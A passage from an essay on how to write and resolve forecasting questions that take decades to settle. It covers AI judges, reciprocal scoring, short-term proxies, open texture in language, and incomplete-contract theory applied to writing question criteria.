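Small errors in the same direction also accumulate. If each of three later markets shifts its forecast a tenth of the way towards 50%, a forecaster today would score best by reporting about 21% for an event with a 10% chance. The best protection is probably to end the chain in a checkable fact, and to test the same method on shorter questions to see in which direction it tends to err.

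*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market for questions whose answers may never be known. After each forecast, the market has some chance of ending. When it ends, it pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the last forecast, using a version of the logarithmic score. The last forecaster has seen the market's whole history and so has more information than the others. This makes honest forecasting an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by departing from it if the others are honest. But if the market closes next week, its last forecaster won't know how people will use the question's terms in 2040.

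### An answer between Yes and No

A panel that can't tell whether an event happened could announce a probability instead of annulling the question. As in a chain, each forecast would be scored by its squared difference from the announced probability, so a forecaster would do best by reporting the probability she expects the panel to announce. Suppose a panel resolved the question about the unmeasured US unemployment rate for October 2025 to 60%. A forecast of 60% would get a perfect score of 0, and a forecast of 90% would get 0.09. As on Augur, forecasters would no longer have a reason to adjust their forecasts for the risk of annulment.

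Forecasters may adjust their probabilities to suit the panel. If a cautious panel moves every answer halfway to 50%, someone who is 90% sure can expect a better score by reporting 70%. Organisers could test for this excess caution by giving the panel old cases with the decisive evidence removed and comparing its probabilities with the known answers.

One commenter on Manheim's proposals suggested settling an interrupted market at its last price instead of using a panel, because that price already combines what traders know. Manheim replied that if a baseball game is stopped near the end, the score at that point is a better guide than a price from before the game. Settling a long forecasting question at the last forecast would also grade forecasters against a number they produced themselves.

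Forecasts about dates can be partly scored before the question resolves. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 80% to AGI arriving after 2035, and 2035 passes without it. Under the logarithmic score, her final score will be log 0.8 plus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual year, conditional on arrival after 2035. The second term can't be above zero, so her score can't exceed log 0.8. Manheim doubted that this would help much, because early limits are loose and tight ones arrive shortly before the question closes. This method also requires everyone to agree that AGI has not arrived.

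### An AI judge chosen in advance

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, proposes using a standardised AI system to judge partly subjective questions. Forecasters would predict what a particular system will conclude, averaged over 20 runs, rather than whether people will generally consider a project a failure. While the question is open, they can test the system on invented accounts of the future, many more times than a human panel could manage. At the due date, the system is given the real evidence. If 14 of its 20 answers are Yes, the question could resolve to 70%.

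Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes a similar proposal in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The creator of a contract would record the exact model version and prompt on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed. Hall's main example is a market on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about whether to follow official information or credible reporting. An AI judge would also have had to choose between the two, but traders could have found out beforehand which it was likely to favor, and it would have had no financial stake in the result.

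Hall concedes that models misread articles and invent facts, but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its tendencies. That is a good answer for traders, but the price can still mislead readers. If everyone knows that the judge relies on official announcements, the price in a market like Venezuela's will reflect the chance that the government declares victory, whether or not it wins.

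Manipulating an AI judge is harder than manipulating a human one, but still possible. Someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to change the outcome of a contract that depended on it, and people could similarly plant false stories for an AI judge to read. Hall recommends using many independent sources. But when a question takes years to resolve, attackers have that long to practise on a fixed model, using the same rehearsals that help honest forecasters.

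Two studies from 2026 tested how well AI systems perform as judges. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. All three were given the same search results, which excluded anything published more than a day after each question's resolution date.

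| Method | Agreement with Kalshi's resolution |
|---|---|
| Each model alone | 81% to 82% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. Discussion made the results worse, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on companies. None of the three models was among the best available by late 2026. Stronger models should make fewer errors, but a panel of them could still share the errors that remain.

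These models had to answer Yes or No, so they couldn't annul a bad question. FutureSearch's resolver could annul questions but hardly ever did. Kota recommends letting the models settle only the questions on which they agree and are confident, and sending the rest to people. The models agreed confidently on 47% of the questions and got 97.9% of those right. That implies they were only about 71% accurate on the rest, so the rule seems to identify the hard cases well, but it leaves more than half of the questions to people.

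*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on harder cases, using 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models searched the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. The best three agreed with the final outcome in 88% to 90% of cases, and the worst in 71%.

A model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. In one dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit before July 2025, the final answer was No, although the BBC and other outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit. A model that gives the same answer may have predicted how UMA's voters would rule rather than judged whether the outfit was a suit. It could also have found the ruling online if it ignored the instruction about dates.

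Wen and colleagues also tested how well models could predict from a question's rules whether it would be disputed. On a set with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed questions, where guessing would give 50%, the best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports, though the models may instead be bad at noticing unclear rules. If the conclusion is correct, more careful proofreading would prevent few disputes, which is a good argument for having a capable judge when the question is resolved.

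Neither study covers a wait of decades. A company may withdraw a model long before 2045, so the question would need one whose files anyone can keep and run. Such a model would still interpret the question's words as people did in 2026. In the image bet, for instance, it could take into account why the bettors had accepted robots in place of people. But it might misread evidence involving institutions and technologies that appeared after its training. The newest model in 2045 would interpret that evidence better, but forecasters in 2026 couldn't try it out in advance.

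### Asking about something sooner

All of these judges still require waiting. A short-term proxy is a question that resolves sooner and whose answer is informative about the later one. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* pairs the question of whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of tasks in fifty years with the question of whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five.

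He suggests that experts in the subject write the proxies and skilled forecasters supply three probabilities: that the proxy comes true, that the long-term event happens if the proxy comes true, and that the event happens if the proxy doesn't. If these are 40%, 70% and 30%, the long-term event has a probability of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. It also follows that the proxy would come true in 61% of the futures where the event happens and fail in 78% of those where it doesn't. A perfect proxy would score 100% on both. The organisers can calculate a proxy's value from these forecasts and pay its writer immediately.

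The weak point is the pair of conditional forecasts, which nobody can check for fifty years. Tereick suggests rewarding them with a "truth serum", a payment rule that compares forecasters with one another. To score a forecaster called Anna, the organiser picks two others at random and finds whose forecast of the proxy was closer to hers. If that person's conditional forecast is not also the closer one, Anna pays a penalty. The rationale is that people who know similar things about the near future should hold similar views about its connection to the distant future. The rule encourages honesty only if forecasters' information is mostly about underlying facts that affect both events, such as the physical limits of computing, and less about chance events. Tereick presented this as a collection of ideas, not a finished result.

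A proxy can also lose its connection to the long-term event, as an AI benchmark does when models approach a perfect score. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) return to Tetlock's idea of question clusters, and want early indicators that each correlate with the long-term outcome but not much with one another. Proxies that resolve early still avoid most of the risk that a question will lose its meaning over time. If that risk is 5% a year, 77% of questions survive five years, but only 8% survive fifty.

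### Forecasters who predict one another

Reciprocal scoring produces a score without waiting for any event. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good track records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer their prediction is. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same.

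They might also agree on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, modelling becomes their best choice too.

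The first experiment tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately, the second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win the same prizes by lottery.

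| Group | Median error on best estimates | Median error on full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better. On best estimates, the first two groups were practically equal. On the full range, which included each person's high and low estimates, those who predicted the superforecasters did slightly worse. This is good evidence that people make a real effort under reciprocal scoring, at least on questions about the same month.

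In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in summer 2020 how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But both teams had also forecast total COVID-19 deaths, and their combined medians were far too low. The median was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by late September. Reciprocal scoring can't detect this kind of shared optimism.

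The method also discourages forecasters from using evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will rarely miss anything important. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the other team may know an unpopular argument about 2050 and reject it, so team size is less reassuring there. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

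Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such scores "silver-standard" and would use them alongside ordinary ones. For every question that can't resolve for years, forecasters would give their own probability and predict the other team's median. The predicted median can be scored within days, while both teams still read the question in much the same way, but the probability can't be scored until the outcome is known and someone has decided what the question meant.

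## Does writing durable criteria presuppose knowing which futures are likely?

A question writer has to choose fallback clauses and judges before the question opens, without knowing what will go wrong. A writer with room for three clauses will aim them at the failures that seem most likely. But judging what is likely over twenty years is forecasting, and people write long-range questions because they lack good forecasts of that kind. If a writer needs such a forecast to write the question, careful drafting can do little for the questions that need it most.

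### The argument in five steps

A sceptic could start from the admission by Metaculus that only criteria anticipating every possible outcome would rule out annulment, and argue as follows:

1. Criteria are fully durable only if they give an answer in every future that could occur.
2. Nobody can write a clause for every such future, so a writer has to choose which ones to cover.
3. Choosing well means covering the likelier futures, and that requires a forecast.
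4. The question exists because nobody has a reliable forecast of those futures.
5. So nobody can write durable criteria without already having what the question was meant to provide.

The argument uses "forecast" in two senses. Take an invented question about whether malaria will kill fewer than 10,000 people in 2040, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). To make it durable, a writer might need to do any of three things:

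- list the ways in which the question could fail;
- rank those failures by probability;
- know how many people malaria will kill.

The question is only about the death toll, and its writer can include a clause about the WHO changing its method without having any view on the toll. Writing durable criteria would be circular only if listing or ranking the ways the question could fail depended on knowing the answer.

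Writers can list failures more easily if they sort them by effect instead of cause. A figure can arrive late, never arrive, change after publication, or keep its name while measuring something else. Those four effects cover most ways statistical sources fail, though they don't help with a word like "restaurant". A budget cut, a war and a fire in a data centre could each leave a year without a figure, and one clause about a missing figure covers all three, along with causes nobody has thought of. The US Treasury's formula for a missing price index worked in October 2025 because it applied whatever the reason for the gap. Kalshi's extension for shutdowns covered only late data.

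### Three clauses for six failures

Ranking does require probabilities, but rough ones are enough. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the writer of the malaria question thinks of six possible failures, no two of which can happen together.

| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| The WHO changes its method | 8% |
| It publishes after the question's deadline | 5% |
| It replaces its single estimate with a range | 3% |
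| It stops estimating malaria deaths | 2% |
| It publishes two conflicting figures | 1% |
| It hands the work to another body | 1% |

Together they give the question a 20% chance of failing. If each clause fully repairs one failure, three clauses aimed at the most likely failures reduce that chance to 4%, while three aimed at the least likely reduce it only to 16%. Three chosen at random would reduce it to 10% on average. Knowing which failures are likely therefore helps a lot, and the sceptic is right to that extent.

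But the writer doesn't need the numbers in the table. If she thought every failure was half as likely as it is, she would still choose the same three clauses. If she ranked the 2% failure above the 3% one, the question would have a 5% chance of failing instead of 4%. Overlooking the change of method would raise that chance more. So would an incomplete list, because a seventh failure with a probability of 10% would leave the question with a 14% chance of failing even if she had ranked the other six correctly.

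### What "otherwise annul" achieves

Metaculus advises writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails, and says the result can be annulment. A writer can cover everything she hasn't thought of by ending the criteria with a sentence like "In any case not covered above, this question will be annulled." The criteria then cover every possible future, and adding that sentence requires no foresight.

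This defeats the argument as the sceptic stated it, because completeness doesn't depend on anticipating anything. Foresight still determines how often the question produces an answer. With the catch-all sentence alone, the malaria question has an 80% chance of producing an answer and is otherwise annulled. Adding the three best clauses raises that chance to 96%. Both versions are complete, but the writer's knowledge of the WHO adds 16 percentage points to the chance of an answer.

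A catch-all clause doesn't remove every dispute, because someone has to decide whether a case is "not covered above". Suppose one clause covers a change of method, and the WHO starts counting deaths to which malaria only contributed but otherwise keeps its method. Readers will disagree about whether that is a new method. The writer can settle such disputes by giving the resolver authority to decide, with a rule to annul the question in case of doubt.

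### When the failure comes with the answer

Annulment does little harm when it is unrelated to the answer. The WHO could publish its estimates late regardless of whether malaria deaths were rising or falling. But it might well stop estimating malaria deaths *because* the disease had almost disappeared, and then the question would be annulled when the true answer was Yes.

Suppose the chance of fewer than 10,000 deaths is only 4%, and the 2% chance that the WHO ends its estimates falls entirely within that 4%. The three clauses for the most likely failures don't cover discontinued estimates, so the question would be void in half of the futures where the answer is Yes. The writer should replace the clause about ranges with one about discontinued estimates, perhaps naming national death records as a substitute. This raises the total chance of failure from 4% to 5%, but the question can still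 be resolved in the futures that matter most to anyone who cares about eradication.

She could notice this without forecasting eradication, just by asking what the WHO would do *if* malaria nearly disappeared. Smallpox, which the WHO declared eradicated in 1980, is a precedent. A conditional question like this is much easier to answer than whether malaria will be eradicated.

The sceptic can reply that some questions are about unprecedented changes. One example is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2045, which has never happened but which some people expect from advanced AI. With growth that fast, national accounts might miss most of the new output, or currencies and statistical agencies might not survive in recognisable form. Suppose such growth has a 20% chance of happening, and the criteria fail in 60% of the futures where it happens but in only 5%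 of the others.

The overall chance of failure is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, which a platform might accept. But three quarters of that chance comes from the futures with explosive growth. The question would be scored Yes in 8% of all futures instead of 20%, and because of selective annulment, a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting about 10%.

Writing better criteria is also harder here than with malaria. To write a good clause, the author would need to know what economic statistics look like during an explosion in growth, and nobody has seen one. This objection is much more serious than the five-step argument, because it doesn't assume that the criteria must be complete, and a catch-all clause doesn't answer it.

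### Words and unforeseen cases

In 1945, the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general reason why no definition can anticipate everything, which he called "open texture". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies.

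Waismann imagines a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life in conditions where ordinary cats stay dead. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and our past use of "cat" doesn't determine which. He also imagines a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's conclusion that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" in which a statement is true or false.

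Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. They can't do the same for open texture because they don't know where the doubt will come from. Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture often appears when an assumption behind a word's normal use fails. In an example they take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, people using the word "mother" could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, but medicine has since made it possible for these to be different women.

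Suppose someone had asked in 1950 whether any woman over 60 would become a mother by 2000. The word "mother" wasn't vague then, and the question would probably have passed a clairvoyance test. But readers would have disagreed about whether a 62-year-old who gave birth using a younger woman's egg counted. The author could have prevented this by writing "give birth" instead of "become a mother". To choose that wording, she only had to name the part of motherhood that interested her, which she could have done without foreseeing egg donation.

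This suggests that writers should describe the feature they care about instead of naming a category. That only works if they know which feature it is, and classification depends on purpose. Shapiro and Roberts point out that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while grouping them with oranges makes more sense for a biologist.

Writers can also leave the definition to science. Many philosophers think that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", refer to whatever science finds the kind to be, and chemists now define gold by its atomic number. But scientists can change a category. In 1950, Waismann used "a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock definition of a planet. A forecaster who predicted then that the solar system would have nine planets in 2010 would have been wrong, because astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006.

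*Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticizes Waismann's idea, arguing among other things that he doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can know. Metaculus draws a similar line between annulment and an Ambiguous resolution. Changing "mother" to "give birth" fixes the wording, but it wouldn't help if the hospital had lost its records.

Open texture makes a complete list of failures impossible, but it doesn't show how often the unlisted ones occur. Waismann's examples were far-fetched, and ordinary problems seem to cause most failures. For instance, missing data caused all three annulments in FutureSearch's sample.

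### Not knowing what one wants

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that because lawmakers are "men, not gods", they are handicapped by relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim.

His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The people who made it have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have decided that peace and quiet matters more than letting people drive there. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers didn't foresee it, which is ignorance of fact. They have also never decided whether to give up a little quiet for children's pleasure, so their aim is indeterminate on this point. When they decide, they make their original aim more definite and settle what "vehicle" means in the rule.

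The five-step argument leaves out this handicap. A rule's author could know that toy cars were certain to appear and still not know whether she wanted to ban them. With a perfect ranking of futures, a question writer would know which cases to think about, but not what she wants to learn in each. The organisers of the Our World in Data tournament foresaw minds living as software and still had to choose whether to count them as human.

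Lawmakers can avoid later choices by permanently fixing the meaning of "vehicle". Hart objects that they would then settle issues "in advance, but also in the dark". The same objection applies to a clause that resolves a forecasting question by a dashboard's last number if the dashboard stops updating. The clause makes the result predictable, but the question's author has chosen an answer for situations she knows nothing about.

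Fixed rules still work well in some areas. A rule against killing is practical because few circumstances change our view of a killing, and the main ones, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Rules about which side of the road to drive on work because it hardly matters which side a country picks as long as everyone knows. This may help explain why Tetlock's questions about national borders and nuclear weapons lasted for decades. A country's first nuclear test matters almost regardless of what else happens, so the question writer has little left to decide.

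Hart describes how, when cases vary too much for a fixed rule, legislatures set a general standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry to charge, and leave the details to a specialised body. It may be best not to penalise anyone until that body has specified what a fair rate is. Similarly, a platform with a question about AGI in 2045 could have a panel publish each year what would count as AGI if it appeared in the next twelve months, and forecasters could revise their probabilities after each ruling. This would be kinder to forecasters than a single ruling at the end, though those who forecast in 2026 and never returned would have answered a somewhat different question.

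### When it pays to decide early

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed the choice between the two in terms of timing and cost. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules tend to be worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

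Suppose a question writer needs two hours to write a good clause covering some failure, while resolving the same problem afterwards would take 20 hours of research and argument. If we count only this time, the clause isn't worth writing unless the failure has a probability above 10%, and none of the six failures in the malaria example is that likely. But if the clause also saves 1,000 forecasters five minutes each of wondering how the question would resolve, it saves 83 hours whether or not the failure happens.

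A clause for an unlikely failure can also be worth writing if many questions share it. If a failure has a 1% probability and the clause is a default for 100 similar questions, the clause would be needed once on average, so two hours of work would save 20 hours. Metaculus' rule about replacing a defunct source with a functional equivalent is one such default. The platform can keep records of how earlier questions failed and choose defaults for the most common failures.

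Rare and peculiar failures are the hardest for a question writer to foresee, and they don't justify the effort of writing a special clause. Even a writer who could foresee some of them can sensibly leave them to a judge, along with a statement of the question's purpose.

### Contracts for goods that nobody can describe

Economists have argued about a similar circularity in contract theory. For a long time they explained gaps in contracts partly by the difficulty of foreseeing or describing what might happen. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) proved that, under certain assumptions, parties who can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs can do as well as if they could describe every future in advance.

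Their simplest example is a buyer who will need one particular good but doesn't yet know which. The right good will be worth, say, $100 to her, and any other will be worth nothing. Under the contract, the seller describes and offers a good when the time comes, and the buyer pays $100 only if she accepts it. This gives the seller an incentive to offer the right good, even though neither side could have described it when they signed. They can divide the gains with a payment at the start.

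Usually the value isn't known in advance either, and the buyer has a reason to understate it. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, explains how a contract can make her tell the truth. Suppose the good is worth $100 to her and she announces $60. The seller can challenge her, and she then pays him a fine and chooses between no trade and buying the good for $80. A buyer who valued it at $60 would refuse, but she gains $20 by buying, which exposes the lie. If she refuses, the challenge fails and the seller pays twice the fine to a third party. With large enough fines, she does best to announce the truth and he does best to challenge only lies.

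If this worked for forecasting, a writer wouldn't need to describe the future at all. Forecasters would state their probabilities now, and a set of challenges would later get them to reveal the true outcome. The table compares the proof's assumptions with the two situations.

| Assumption | Buyer and seller | Forecasters on a public question |
|---|---|---|
| People can assign probabilities to their payoffs | Each has some idea of what the deal could be worth | Each knows her score for a Yes and for a No |
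| Everyone involved learns what happened | They can inspect the good | Often true, but not if the evidence is missing |
| The contract treats two futures differently only if someone's preferences differ between them | The buyer wants the good more in some futures than in others | A forecaster wants the same answer whatever happened |
| People can't renegotiate, or they dislike risk | Doubtful, because both may gain from a new deal | Thousands of strangers can hardly renegotiate |

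The proof's assumption about preferences seems to fail for forecasting. The buyer's choice reveals the good's value because a good worth $100 is more attractive at $80 than one worth $60. But a forecaster who said 90% wants the question to resolve Yes whether or not the event happened. She would make the same choice in either case, so no menu of choices can reveal whether it happened.

Maskin and Tirole describe a similar exception. Suppose a worker who makes an effort always produces a blue widget and one who shirks always produces a red one. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that pays only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. If the parties can't foresee the colours, they can't write that contract and have to base pay on the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck. Maskin and Tirole conclude that people must be able to describe such signals in advance. In scoring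 a forecast, the outcome is a signal like the colour, so the theorem doesn't free question writers from having to describe it or appoint a judge.

Part of the idea still applies to forecasting questions. Maskin and Tirole's parties don't know what will happen, but they know what would matter to them, and they write the contract in those terms. Similarly, a question about whether any cause will kill a tenth of humanity within five years covers disasters that its author can't imagine, which a list of pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids would miss.

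### Deciding who decides

The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts stay incomplete. They assume that the parties don't mind risk, can't involve a third party and can always renegotiate. Renegotiation matters because the seller and the buyer would rather split a fine than give it to an outsider. If the buyer gets a large enough share, she again has a reason to make a valid challenge fail.

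Maskin answered that the model depends on the parties being indifferent to risk. If the seller dislikes risk, the contract can replace his fine with a coin toss in which he either pays the buyer a large sum or receives it from her. The risk would deter false challenges without rewarding the buyer, whose average gain from the toss is zero.

Each side had doubts about its own position. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart wrote that he wasn't comfortable with assumptions as strong as those in the reply. But he knew of no real contract that had used Maskin and Tirole's mechanism in the eighteen years since their paper, and concluded that people aren't fully rational. Maskin conceded that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. The theorem shows that the circle can be broken in principle, but nobody has shown that people can do it.

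Oliver Hart's own work offers question writers something more practical. In his example, a power plant builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal for many years, but coal can contain so many impurities that the contract can't define purity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem, and the contract allows the mine to supply coal full of it. The plant's owners could not have predicted ash, but they could predict that the contract would leave something out and that whoever controlled the mine would then have the advantage. They can protect themselves by buying the mine, which gives them the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

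A question writer can be fairly sure that a twenty-year question will run into a problem she hasn't thought of, and she can decide now who will rule on it and for what purpose. Choosing a judge requires some foresight about people and institutions, but not about the subject of the question.

In the AI research paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield similarly compare an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, because its designers can't specify the right behaviour for every situation. They point out that people who sign incomplete contracts rely on laws and social norms to fill the gaps.

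### Where the circle closes

This circularity seems harmless for most questions. The common failures are familiar, so a writer can group them by their effect on the question, rank them roughly by likelihood, and leave the rest to a catch-all clause and a judge. She can also publish a draft and ask forecasters how likely it is to fail, and why. Their answers can improve her ranking, so her first guess only has to be good enough to lead to a better draft.

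People often neglect foresight that would take very little effort. For example, the fallback clauses in LIBOR contracts could also have covered a permanent end to the rate without anyone having to predict when or why it would end.

Some evidence weighs against this optimism. The AI models that Wen and colleagues tested could barely tell from a question's rules whether it would be disputed, so knowing how questions usually fail may not help much in predicting which ones will. But a writer can include the same few clauses in every question without knowing which ones will need them.

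The argument that this is a vicious circle is stronger when a question's criteria fail because of the developments it asks about. A writer can test for this by checking whether each possible failure is as likely if the answer is No as if it is Yes. If so, she can deal with it without forecasting the answer. Otherwise, she needs to know at least what would happen under each answer, and for unprecedented changes she may not know that.

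Question 3479, on weakly general AI, has failures of both kinds. Its author could have replaced the defunct Loebner Prize with a Turing test of his own without needing any opinion about AI. But to see in 2020 that the limit on SAT exams in the training data would become a problem, he would have had to foresee how general AI would develop, which is a large part of what the question was about.

Even so, he could have written a more durable clause without that knowledge. A requirement that the system solve exam problems it had not seen before would have kept its meaning after training methods changed.

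The word "unified" is harder to fix. With a perfect forecast in 2020, the author would have known that a model might train a separate program to play the Atari game, but he would still have had to decide whether the model and the program counted as one system.
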